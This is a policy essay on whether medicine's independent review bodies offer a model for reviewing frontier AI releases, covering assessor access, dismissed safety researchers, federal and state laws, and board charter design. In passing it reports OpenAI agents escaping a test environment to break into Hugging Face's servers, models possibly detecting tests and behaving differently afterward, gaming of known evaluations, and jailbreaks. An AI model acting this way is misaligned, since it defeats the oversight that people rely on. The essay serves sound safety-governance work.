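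Several safety researchers were disappointed. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded that no standards exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Nightingale researchers feared that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

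Mowshowitz is glad that the program exists, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything, but regards it as a retreat from Altman's promise. Both points are fair. The assessors' right to describe what they could not see matters a lot, because it lets readers discount a reassuring report based on limited access. By contrast, the public learned only years later, from reporters, how the Vioxx trial's monitoring board had actually worked.

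### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. On 8 October the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied wrongdoing in an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and other oversight groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

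OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the researchers had shared.

Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter said Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' behavior open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also warned that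 the company's statements about the case had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since an employee assigned to brief an outside assessor can still share more than the company's rules allow. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the researchers shared. Whoever is right, other OpenAI employees who know that three colleagues lost their jobs after dealing with outside organizations have a reason to say less to the next assessor.

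This matters more for AI than for a drug trial. A monitoring board can do most of its work from its statistician's report, without talking to the sponsor's staff. An embedded assessor has many models, logs and internal tests to choose from, and often needs an employee to point out which are worth looking at. Von Arx told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots.

The November agreements made Apollo's conversations with OpenAI staff more formal. OpenAI approves a list of employees who may speak to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, though it can ask to talk to people who are not on the list. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

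Clear rules give some protection to the listed employees, who know that they are allowed to talk. They don't help an employee who has noticed a problem that management would rather not discuss, because that person can't approach Apollo in private. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within their own company, but it doesn't cover reports to outside assessors.

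### Federal testing

Under President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, now numbered Executive Order 14409, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access, but only to some models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the government picks them. National security agencies develop a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. A model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government then asks participating developers for access to it before selected "trusted partners" get it.

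The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standards and decides which models meet them. The federation objects that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the position to catch a mistake. There is a good reason for secrecy, since publishing a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government treats two companies' models alike. And because the threshold concerns cyberattacks, the process might not cover a model that is poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon.

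The order left the details to a voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the administration had finalized the framework and would discuss it with companies the next day, but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In October the Federation of American Scientists described the criteria for trusted partners as unpublished, so at least that part of the framework was probably still not public.

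The Commerce Department's own testing center began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff can test a model and tell the developer what they find, but they can't order the developer to delay the release.

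*AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News on 8 November, states that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices, which raised concerns about the center's independence. An informal reporting line does not prove that anyone has changed a test result, but CAISSI's testers are ordinary government staff without the fixed terms that FDA advisers have, and the same administration had already pressed Anthropic and OpenAI over individual models in June. A developer told to wait could not easily know whether the testers had found a danger or the White House had another reason.

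### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk and describes how much outside evaluators were involved, if at all. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full version for five years. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

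New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places similar requirements on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban. It would have given developers a legal standard to meet before a release, but no outside panel would have decided whether they had met it.

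Illinois went further than either on outside review. From 2028, SB 315 will require each large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" (quoted in Charnock et al.). The developer hires the auditor, as a drug company hires its monitoring board. But the audit covers whether the developer has complied with the law, including its duties concerning its own safety framework, so a developer could pass by following a weak framework. An annual audit could also come long after customers had started using several newly released models.

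Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have accepted a broader duty, which no American state imposes, to ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models.

### Which arrangements resemble medicine's panels

| | Who appoints the reviewers | What they see | Who controls publication | Can they delay a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation | Management's briefings and some assessors' full findings | OpenAI | Yes |
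| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees | What the company shares with them | No regular reports on releases | Only indirectly, through the board |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, by agreement with Anthropic | Roughly what internal risk assessors see | METR, subject to redactions | No |
| Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI | The assessors, subject to OpenAI's terms | Selected models, records and staff | The assessors, subject to redactions and delays | No |
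| Federal testers | The government | Models that developers volunteer | The government | No |

METR's team at Anthropic comes closest to a monitoring board because it sees confidential evidence while work is under way and answers to an outside organization. Apollo and Transluce do the same kind of work for shorter periods and with less access. Unlike a monitoring board, all three can address the public directly. But none has a charter that says which results should lead it to recommend holding back a model, and none has to make a recommendation before a release. They usually review a training run, a monitoring system or a company's internal practices. They also see the evidence after the developer does, whereas a monitoring board sees it first.

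OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee looks more like a trial's steering committee, which includes the sponsor's own people. Anthropic's Trust does not closely resemble either medical panel, because its main job is to choose directors. The federal testers do similar work to the FDA's review staff but do not make an approval decision. The Illinois auditors will check a company's compliance rather than its models.

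The United States has no equivalent of an FDA advisory committee for frontier AI models. No outside panel questions a developer in public about a model it wants to release, hears government scientists present a competing analysis, or votes. METR's published reviews contain some of the information in an FDA briefing document, but the developer can remove the evidence, and a review may be published months after the model is released.

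## Whether the comparison with drugs holds for frontier models

The argument for copying medicine's outside reviewers has four premises:

1. A developer has an interest in releasing its model, and that interest can bias its judgment of the risks.
2. Outsiders can judge the evidence about those risks.
3. The evidence exists before release.
4. The developer can delay or reverse a release at an acceptable cost.

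If all four are true, outsiders should see the evidence before the developer decides whether to release. All four are true of the heart failure tablet. The sponsor wants to sell it, and a cardiologist with no ties to the sponsor can read the death counts. The trial ends before sales begin, and pharmacies can stop dispensing the tablet if it turns out to be dangerous.

AI developers have a commercial interest in release, and they may have less reason than drug companies to worry about the victims. A patient who dies from a drug was the company's customer, and the family can sue. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital may never have dealt with the developer. Developers don't always put commercial interest first, and Anthropic restricted Mythos. But medicine uses monitoring boards without assuming that every sponsor is dishonest. The comparison's other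 premises are harder to defend.

### The conditions behind drug approval

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. They then ask what conditions an industry must meet for this to work. The table lists those conditions and how well frontier models meet them in late 2026.

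| Condition | Drugs | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable product | One molecule | Partly, because users can modify a model |
| Identifiable firm | The sponsor | Yes for the original developer, less so for those who modify its model |
| Measurable risk | Known side effects, counted in thousands of patients | Partly for capabilities, not for catastrophes |
| Observable testing | Sponsors must notify the FDA before a trial | Mostly by the developer's invitation |
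| Observable development | Hard to sell a new drug in secret | Large training runs are visible, internal use much less so |
| Manageable industry | Yes | Yes in the United States, but not worldwide |

A customer can train a released model further on new data, or connect it to software that lets it act on its own. Either change can make the model more dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell point out that such changes also make evidence hard to pool. Thousands of companies running differently modified models don't produce one body of data the way thousands of patients taking the same pill do. Legislators can decide which models to review by setting a threshold for computing power, as California did, but they would still have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

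Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, which makes the industry easier to supervise, but some developers are outside a regulator's reach. During the White House debate in May 2026, one presidential adviser argued that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*. Border officials can detain a shipment of foreign pills but can't stop people from downloading a model. Foreign rules may not stay looser, though. Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe once regulated drugs less strictly than the United States and then moved toward the American standard.

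Carpenter and Ezell consider risk measurement perhaps the most important mismatch between drugs and frontier models. Drug reviewers know where to look for most dangers. Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, for example, and statisticians have good models of how often it occurs. Nobody has a comparable list of the harms a frontier model could cause, let alone their probabilities. Developers rely heavily on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to stress tests of banks, which find only the problems somebody thought to test for. The tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

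*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still finds no stable scientific consensus, and reports that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. The FDA has little experience with generative AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that the agency had not authorized any medical device based on it, although that may partly reflect what companies have submitted.

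Outsiders can still judge some of the evidence. A security expert can check whether a model has found a real software flaw, because an attack using the flaw either works or doesn't. METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring system that the company had missed. A security expert would have much more trouble estimating how likely someone is to use the model to shut down a hospital. The second premise therefore holds for what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, but not for the total risk of releasing it.

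Outsiders also need to know that the developer has run the tests and reported them honestly. Even in medicine, companies don't always run the tests they promise. For drugs approved in 2008, they had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies five years later, according to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, Carpenter and Ezell add, but frontier AI has no examining workforce close to that size.

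### How much a limited release can reveal

A developer can test a model's abilities before release but can't observe how the public will use it. The developer could imitate a clinical trial by first releasing the model to a limited group and counting the harms.

Suppose each use of the model has the same small probability p of causing a serious harm, independently of the others. The probability of no harm in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5 percent:

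(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

| Uses without a harm | Upper bound on the rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 in 667 |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

A million harmless uses are good evidence against a harm that happens once in 100,000 uses, but almost no evidence against one that happens once in ten million. At that lower rate, a million uses would pass without incident about 90 percent of the time. After general release, a model used a billion times a day would cause about 100 such harms daily.

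Society can cope with 100 stolen passwords a day while the developer fixes the problem. But even one catastrophe is too many, and counting incidents cannot provide the necessary assurance, because a developer would need three model lifetimes of use without a catastrophe to show with 95 percent confidence that the model will cause fewer than one on average over its lifetime.

Drug trials have the same limitation. The 2,000 patients who took the heart failure tablet are too few to rule out that it causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000. The FDA depends on reports from doctors after approval to find rarer side effects. Regulators can tolerate this because a rare side effect usually hurts patients one at a time, so the FDA can act after the first cases.

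The formula also assumes that early users resemble later ones. If the first users are companies the developer has vetted, very few of them will be criminals, however many requests they send. A limited release can therefore reveal a lot about accidents but very little about deliberate attacks.

A developer has to test directly whether the model could help with an attack. Such a test measures ability rather than harm, much as torcetrapib's early studies measured cholesterol rather than heart attacks. A model that writes a working attack may do little damage if defenders have already fixed the flaw, and a model may fail the test only because the testers were unskilled. The evidence available before release is therefore useful but incomplete, and weakest for the worst harms.

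### Risks with no close medical counterpart

Most patients want their drugs to work as intended. Some drugs, such as opioids, attract misuse, but people don't usually work together to find ways of using drugs to harm others. Some AI users search for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and share what they find. A reported jailbreak prompted the Commerce Department's order against two Anthropic models in June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). Even if reviewers correctly conclude that a model's safeguards work, someone could defeat them the following week.

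Developers also change their models after release. A drug company can't change the approved formula of its tablet without going back to the FDA, but an AI developer can retrain a model, loosen its safeguards or give it new tools. Reviewers who approved a model in March may know little about the version in use three months later.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can copy and run it. No number of inspectors could then collect every copy, whereas a drug recall depends on finding physical objects. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, describes a recall from 1937, when an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous chemical used in antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect what remained, and they recovered 234 gallons, though more than 100 people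 died.

A model that runs only on its developer's computers is easier to withdraw than a drug. ChinaTechNews reports that Anthropic took both models offline for more than two weeks after the order in June. The interruption hurt customers, but it shows that a developer can reverse this kind of release within days. The fourth premise therefore depends on how the developer releases the model. A developer that plans to publish the weights can delay the release but can't reverse it, so a review beforehand matters far more.

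Drugs that fail in trials mostly go unused, but someone could steal an unreleased AI model, and its developer may already be using it for work. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment, so a review tied to the release date would have come too late. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes earlier oversight, in which developers would notify the government before large training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually perhaps need approval to begin training.

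Finally, an AI model may be able to detect that it is being tested, which a drug can't do. Carpenter and Ezell mention the concern that training may encourage advanced models to behave well during tests and differently afterward. A developer can disguise a test as ordinary use but can't be certain that the model hasn't detected it.

### Earlier proposals for an "FDA for AI"

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he favored creating an agency to license the most capable AI systems and revoke licenses when necessary. Several researchers then worked out what drug-style regulation of AI might involve.

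The most direct proposal is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop. They interviewed 20 experts, compared general-purpose models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, and concluded that the models were at least as complex and could be just as dangerous. *Safe before sale* argues that developers should have to prove a model's safety to a regulator before selling it, with outside audits as part of the process. It acknowledges that compliance costs could favor large companies, that the FDA mostly judges products for narrow uses, and that a regulator might rely too much on the industry's expertise.

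In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute was more doubtful about reviewing the models themselves. It found that the FDA's methods fit finished applications better. A regulator can check whether software for screening job applicants does what its seller says it should, but a general-purpose model has no single job to test. For those models, the institute thought the rules that protect the financial system might be a better guide. Many of the experts it consulted did not want an FDA for AI, "at least not in that exact form". But the institute concluded that a regulator has the most power before a product reaches the market, and that the FDA's demands had forced companies to learn how their drugs work.

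*Certified Safe* proposes a system based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before training any model above a computing threshold. During training, it would agree with the regulator on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one, and could release the model only after meeting them all. This would let the regulator tailor its tests to each model. The system would work only if the list covered everything important and the experiments were reliable, both of which the proposal describes as major challenges. Another challenge is that a developer might use an uncertified model internally.

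Policy moved away from these ideas for a while. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report some test results, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. An early draft of Trump's own June 2026 order would have required a 90-day review before release instead of the voluntary 30 days, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order voluntary review*.

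Congress has since revived the idea of a veto. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were discussing a power to block unsafe models and a federal override of state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). They were also considering a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

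*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three more proposals made by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to what Stein and Dunlop wanted, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Democrats won both chambers in November and plan to require independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). A bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

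### The case against approval before release

Critics of an FDA for AI point to patients who died waiting for drugs. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a newsletter post responding to Kevin Hassett's remark, gives the example of the heart drug propranolol, which the FDA approved three years after Europe did. The post cites an estimate by unnamed experts that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. It also mentions the AIDS patients and activists who protested outside the FDA in 1988 to demand experimental treatments.

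Drug regulators have an incentive to be too slow, because the public blames them when an approved drug kills people but rarely notices the deaths caused by waiting. An AI regulator would probably have the same incentive, and delaying a model could affect medicine, computer security and scientific research at once.

The post's comparison of timescales is less fair. It compares the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model typically stays current, but most of a drug's development time goes into research and trials, not the FDA's decision. Carpenter and Ezell likewise say the main cost of approval comes from the experiments a regulator requires rather than the decision itself. A 30-day review would take up 7 to 10 percent of a model's 10 to 15 months, and a 90-day review 20 to 30 percent. A review as long as the FDA's, which takes most of a year, would use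 up most of that time, and the critics are right that this would be unworkable.

People waiting for a new model can usually keep using the old one and miss only the improvement, whereas many AIDS patients in 1988 had no good alternative. The improvement could still be very valuable, for example to a hospital that needs to find flaws in its software before attackers do. Giving such users early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos, reduces the harm from delay without releasing the model to everyone.

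The second objection is that regulation protects large companies, which can pay for lawyers and survive delays. Stein and Dunlop accept this, and the AI Now Institute agrees that the FDA's hurdles have reduced competition among drug companies. The best reply is to require review only for the most expensive models. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training one at more than $100 million in 2024, and a company with that much to spend can also pay for a review. This reply is weaker if training becomes much cheaper, or if a university that modifies a published model also has to seek approval.

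A regulator can also become too close to the companies it oversees. The FDA negotiates with drug companies over the fees that fund much of its review work. The AI Now Institute notes that Scott Gottlieb joined Pfizer's board within four months of announcing his resignation as FDA commissioner. An AI agency would need to hire people with rare skills, most of whom work for AI developers.

Critics also argue that requiring approval for a model that produces text is a prior restraint, a government restriction on speech before publication. American courts are very suspicious of such restrictions. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an approval process would contain enough procedural safeguards to be constitutional even if the First Amendment protects language models. That seems too confident, because drug approval puts the burden of proof on the company. In *Freedman v. Maryland*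 (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must bear that burden and go to court promptly. Courts might treat a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks differently from a film, but if they applied the same rule, the agency would have to prove each model dangerous and would not work much like the FDA.

### Licensing and advice

Most of these objections concern an agency that can forbid a release. Outside advisers could not do this, so people can consistently reject an FDA for AI and still want something like a monitoring board or an advisory committee.

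| Objection | Against a licensing agency | Against outside advice |
|---|---|---|
| Delay costs lives | Strong if reviews are long | Weak, because the developer need not wait |
| Rules favor large companies | Serious | Weaker, because advice costs less than a licensing process |
| Prior restraint | Serious and unsettled | Weak, because the developer may publish anyway |
| Nobody can measure the worst risks | Serious, because the agency must still say yes or no | Weaker, because advisers can explain their uncertainty |
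| Review gives false reassurance | Applies | Applies |

Even *Out of Control* supports voluntary testing, shared standards and early access for people who defend computer systems. The government can also separate advice from decisions. For the classified cyberattack test under the June order, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centers do the assessments and government agencies keep the final decision. Those centers accept little outside work, so they don't depend on the developers for money.

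False reassurance is a serious objection to advice as well. Customers might trust a model because a respected panel had reviewed it, even though the panel could measure only some of the model's abilities. A panel reduces this danger by publishing the limits of its evidence, but many people will hear only that experts reviewed the model.

Opponents of licensing may also fear that advice will lead to it. David Sacks worried that even the voluntary reviews in Trump's order might become mandatory, according to Tech Policy Press. Drug law did develop in that direction. Under the 1906 law, the federal government could only act against drugs already on sale. It gained the power to demand evidence of safety in 1938, after the poisonings, and proof of effectiveness in 1962. But Congress had to pass a new law for each step, so developers that accept advice now would not be giving any agency a veto.

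People who want a veto object to purely advisory review because a developer could publish a model's weights despite a unanimous warning and then be unable to take them back. Carpenter and Ezell favor learning from lighter forms of regulation before requiring approval, but they concede that the most severe harms might be hard to recover from. The case for going beyond advice is therefore strongest for models that could do catastrophic damage and that nobody could recall.

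## Which features would carry over to model release decisions

An AI developer could appoint an outside review board without waiting for Congress. It would have to decide which of medicine's rules to copy, and copying only the visible ones would achieve little. For example, the FDA's 2025 expert panels resembled advisory committees, but Daval and Kesselheim say nobody screened the panelists for conflicts of interest in advance, RAPS reports.

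### Proposals and experiments so far

Few published proposals for reviewing AI releases use a monitoring board or an FDA advisory committee as their model. Charnock and colleagues borrow mainly from the inspection of banks, nuclear plants and meat producers. An American slaughterhouse, for example, cannot operate without a federal inspector present. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) draws on audits in finance, aviation and nuclear power. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) starts from bodies such as the Federal Reserve. AI Now Institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation* comes closer because it includes expert panels among the groups that exchange information with FDA staff and drug developers.

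The idea of a release board is older than most of these proposals. Before ChatGPT existed, *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) proposed a board to develop norms for releasing large models to outside researchers, not to the public.

Companies have also tried outside boards, with mixed results. In 2019 Google closed an AI advisory council about a week after announcing it, following protests over its membership. In 2022 nine of the 11 members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-carrying drones in schools without consulting the board.

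Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay up on Facebook and Instagram, has lasted longer. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations at least in part. Yoshino and Lemos are members of the board, so they have an interest in its reputation. Mistakes in the board's cases are also easier to reverse than mistakes in model releases, because Meta can restore a post that it wrongly took down.

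### Rules agreed before the results arrive

An AI developer could copy a monitoring board's charter almost unchanged. The charter would need to define "release" carefully, so that it covers internal use, limited access, later retraining and the publication of weights.

The charter must also require the developer to bring those decisions to the board. Axon's advisers could not advise on a plan because they had not heard about it. Charnock and colleagues also warn that if reviews are at the developer's discretion, a company may ask for one mainly when it expects good news.

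A recommendation about a model can go out of date within weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse when an important assumption stops being true. A board's charter could apply the same rule to its recommendations. If the board approved a model without internet access, the developer would have to return to the board before connecting it.

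Stopping boundaries partly resemble the halting commitments in safety frameworks, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists. But the developer usually chooses the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) objects to this arrangement and calls for governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds. It gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google said had crossed an early-warning level for cyberattacks. Google alone had decided where that level was, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next.

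A threshold also has to allow for chance. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can take over a company's computer network without human help. It tries the model on 50 realistic test networks and considers a success rate of 20 percent dangerous. A model with exactly that rate would succeed on 10 networks on average, but it would succeed on 5 or fewer about 5 percent of the time and on 16 or more about 3 percent of the time. The charter therefore has to specify whether an uncertain result counts for or against release.

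| When the board treats the threshold as exceeded | Successes needed, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Only if the true rate is very probably above 20% | 16 or more |
| If the observed rate is above 20% | 11 or more |
| Unless the true rate is very probably below 20% | 6 or more |

A model that succeeds 13 times is acceptable under the most lenient rule and unacceptable under the other two. Monitoring boards require less proof of harm than of benefit, and the same reasoning supports using the strictest rule for capabilities that could kill many people. That rule would produce more false alarms. A model with a true success rate of only 10 percent would exceed the strictest threshold 38 percent of the time, though a developer could reduce that figure by testing on more networks.

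Repeated testing raises the chance that a model passes by luck, just as repeated looks at trial data raise the chance of a false positive. A model with a true rate of 20 percent has a 4.8 percent chance of passing the strictest rule in a single test. If the developer tests it on ten fresh sets of networks and reports only the best result, the chance of a pass rises to 1 − 0.952¹⁰, or about 39 percent. The developer must therefore report every run to the board, including those it considers failed experiments.

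### What the board sees and where it talks

The drug-trial practice of hiding results from the company does not carry over, because engineers need a model's test results to find and fix its faults. A board can instead hide the test from them. If the engineers know which 50 networks the board will test the model on, they can train it to do badly on those while it remains dangerous on others. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to choose their own measures and protect those measures from gaming.

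A separate route for reporting results would carry over to model release decisions. Caputo pointed out in 2024 that OpenAI's chief executive appointed the Safety Advisory Group, while the board of directors depended on that group and a related team for warnings about dangerous models. The chief executive, whom the directors were supposed to oversee, therefore had a great deal of influence over what they heard. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) describes product teams at one developer helping to review test results before leadership decides on a release. The board should hear from product staff, who often know how customers will use a model. But the people who ran the tests should send their results directly to the board at the same time as they send them to management.

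Charnock and colleagues suggest a useful standard for access. Outside assessors should have the same access as employees doing similar risk assessments or as senior alignment researchers, depending on the task. The developer should grant requests for more access unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the assessors.

Seven part-time board members could not make much use of such access themselves. They would need a counterpart to a trial's independent statistician, and embedded assessors are well suited to the job. The assessors could examine the models and logs full time, while the board weighed their findings and made the recommendation.

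Every additional person with access makes leaks more likely. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents that third parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Supervised reading rooms, company laptops and logs of which files people open would reduce the risk, and developers already use some of these measures with assessors.

Closed sessions need a different justification at an AI developer, because a release has no ongoing trial that disclosure could bias. Members would still need privacy to discuss how an attack works and to question employees without managers present. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves in front of reviewers, and an executive in the room would make that worse.

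Secrecy in a trial ends when the trial ends. A charter for an AI board could likewise set an end date for each kind of secret. For example, details of a software flaw could be released once its maker has fixed it. The nuclear industry's practice is a less attractive precedent. Homewood and colleagues describe how an industry association reviews power plants confidentially, and a plant may then announce that it was reviewed. Charnock and colleagues caution that such an announcement can create a false sense of security, because people may assume that a reviewed company passed.

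### Members who can afford to disagree

Conflict screening would have to cover shares, job offers, consulting, research grants and ties to competitors. Charnock and colleagues would bar significant commercial ties to the developer and any payment that depends on the findings. They would not exclude everyone who had ever worked with an AI company, since few other people have the necessary knowledge. They suggest managing lesser conflicts by disclosure and requiring assessors to wait before taking a job with the developer or its competitors. Brundage and colleagues also want a waiting period for people moving from the industry into auditing.

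Waiting periods would rule out contracts like the one Merck gave the chair of the Vioxx board. But a developer cannot impose criminal penalties like those that apply to FDA advisers. It can only write contracts, and it has little reason to enforce them against a member who has become friendlier to it. Someone outside the company should therefore screen members and publish their interests. Brundage and colleagues also recommend standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

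A developer could indemnify board members on the terms used in the best medical contracts, and the federal spending law that hampers NIH would not apply because the company would be spending its own money. Embedded assessors need more than indemnity, because a tester who breaks into a developer's monitoring system as part of the job could face a claim for unauthorized access. Charnock and colleagues recommend a contractual safe harbor, in which the developer promises not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope.

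A safe harbor binds only the developer. If criminals used the model to attack a hospital, the hospital could still sue the board members who had recommended release, so the members would also need the indemnity.

Medical advisers have weak protection from removal, as the dismissal of the CDC's vaccine advisers showed. Yoshino and Lemos recommend fixed, staggered terms, removal only for cause, and funding that the company cannot take back. Meta has funded its Oversight Board through a trust for several years at a time, so it cannot withhold pay in response to an unwelcome ruling. Caputo proposes similar protection for a developer's internal safety staff, with separate funding and appointments that the directors must ratify.

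A private company can give its advisers stronger protection from removal than the government can. The Supreme Court's reasons for letting the health secretary remove advisers apply to federal officers, not to people a company hires by contract. But a contract may not keep an adviser in the job, because if the company breaks it, a court will often order compensation instead of reinstatement. Rights attached to a special class of shares, like those held by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, are usually easier to enforce than contract rights.

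Even strong legal powers can fail. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, but he returned within days and most of those directors left. Caputo concludes that formal independence at the top may not be enough. A release board would ask for much less than a change of chief executive, so employees and investors might resist it less, but it would also have much less power than OpenAI's directors had.

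### Putting the advice on the record

The public hearing would be the hardest feature of medical review to apply to AI releases. Drug companies answer an advisory committee's questions because they want the FDA's approval, and the agency's own scientists present a competing analysis. An AI developer would have to promise to attend, and someone would have to pay independent staff to examine its evidence, since otherwise the hearing would present only the developer's analysis.

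The redactions would also have to go further than the FDA's, because with an AI model, part of the result may itself be dangerous. A full account of a successful attack would teach readers how to repeat it. A public record could give the number of networks the model took over and describe the safeguards in general terms, but leave out the prompts and the flaws the model exploited. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that current plans for public reports assign nobody to settle disputes over redactions, and suggests appointing an adjudicator and filing an unredacted copy with a regulator.

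Time is another obstacle. Zuckerman notes that FDA committee members receive the company's evidence and the agency's critique weeks before a meeting. A developer that finishes its tests a month before launch leaves almost no time for outsiders to write a critique, let alone for members to read it.

A recorded vote would be much easier to carry over. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) wants the FDA to hold one at every committee meeting that reviews a medical product, and to omit it only when the subject is policy. An AI developer's board can publish its vote count because the developer already knows the results, so a monitoring board's reason for keeping the count private does not apply. The charter should also set the wording of the question. "Should the company release this model to the public on the planned date?" is harder to evade than "Are the safeguards reasonable?"

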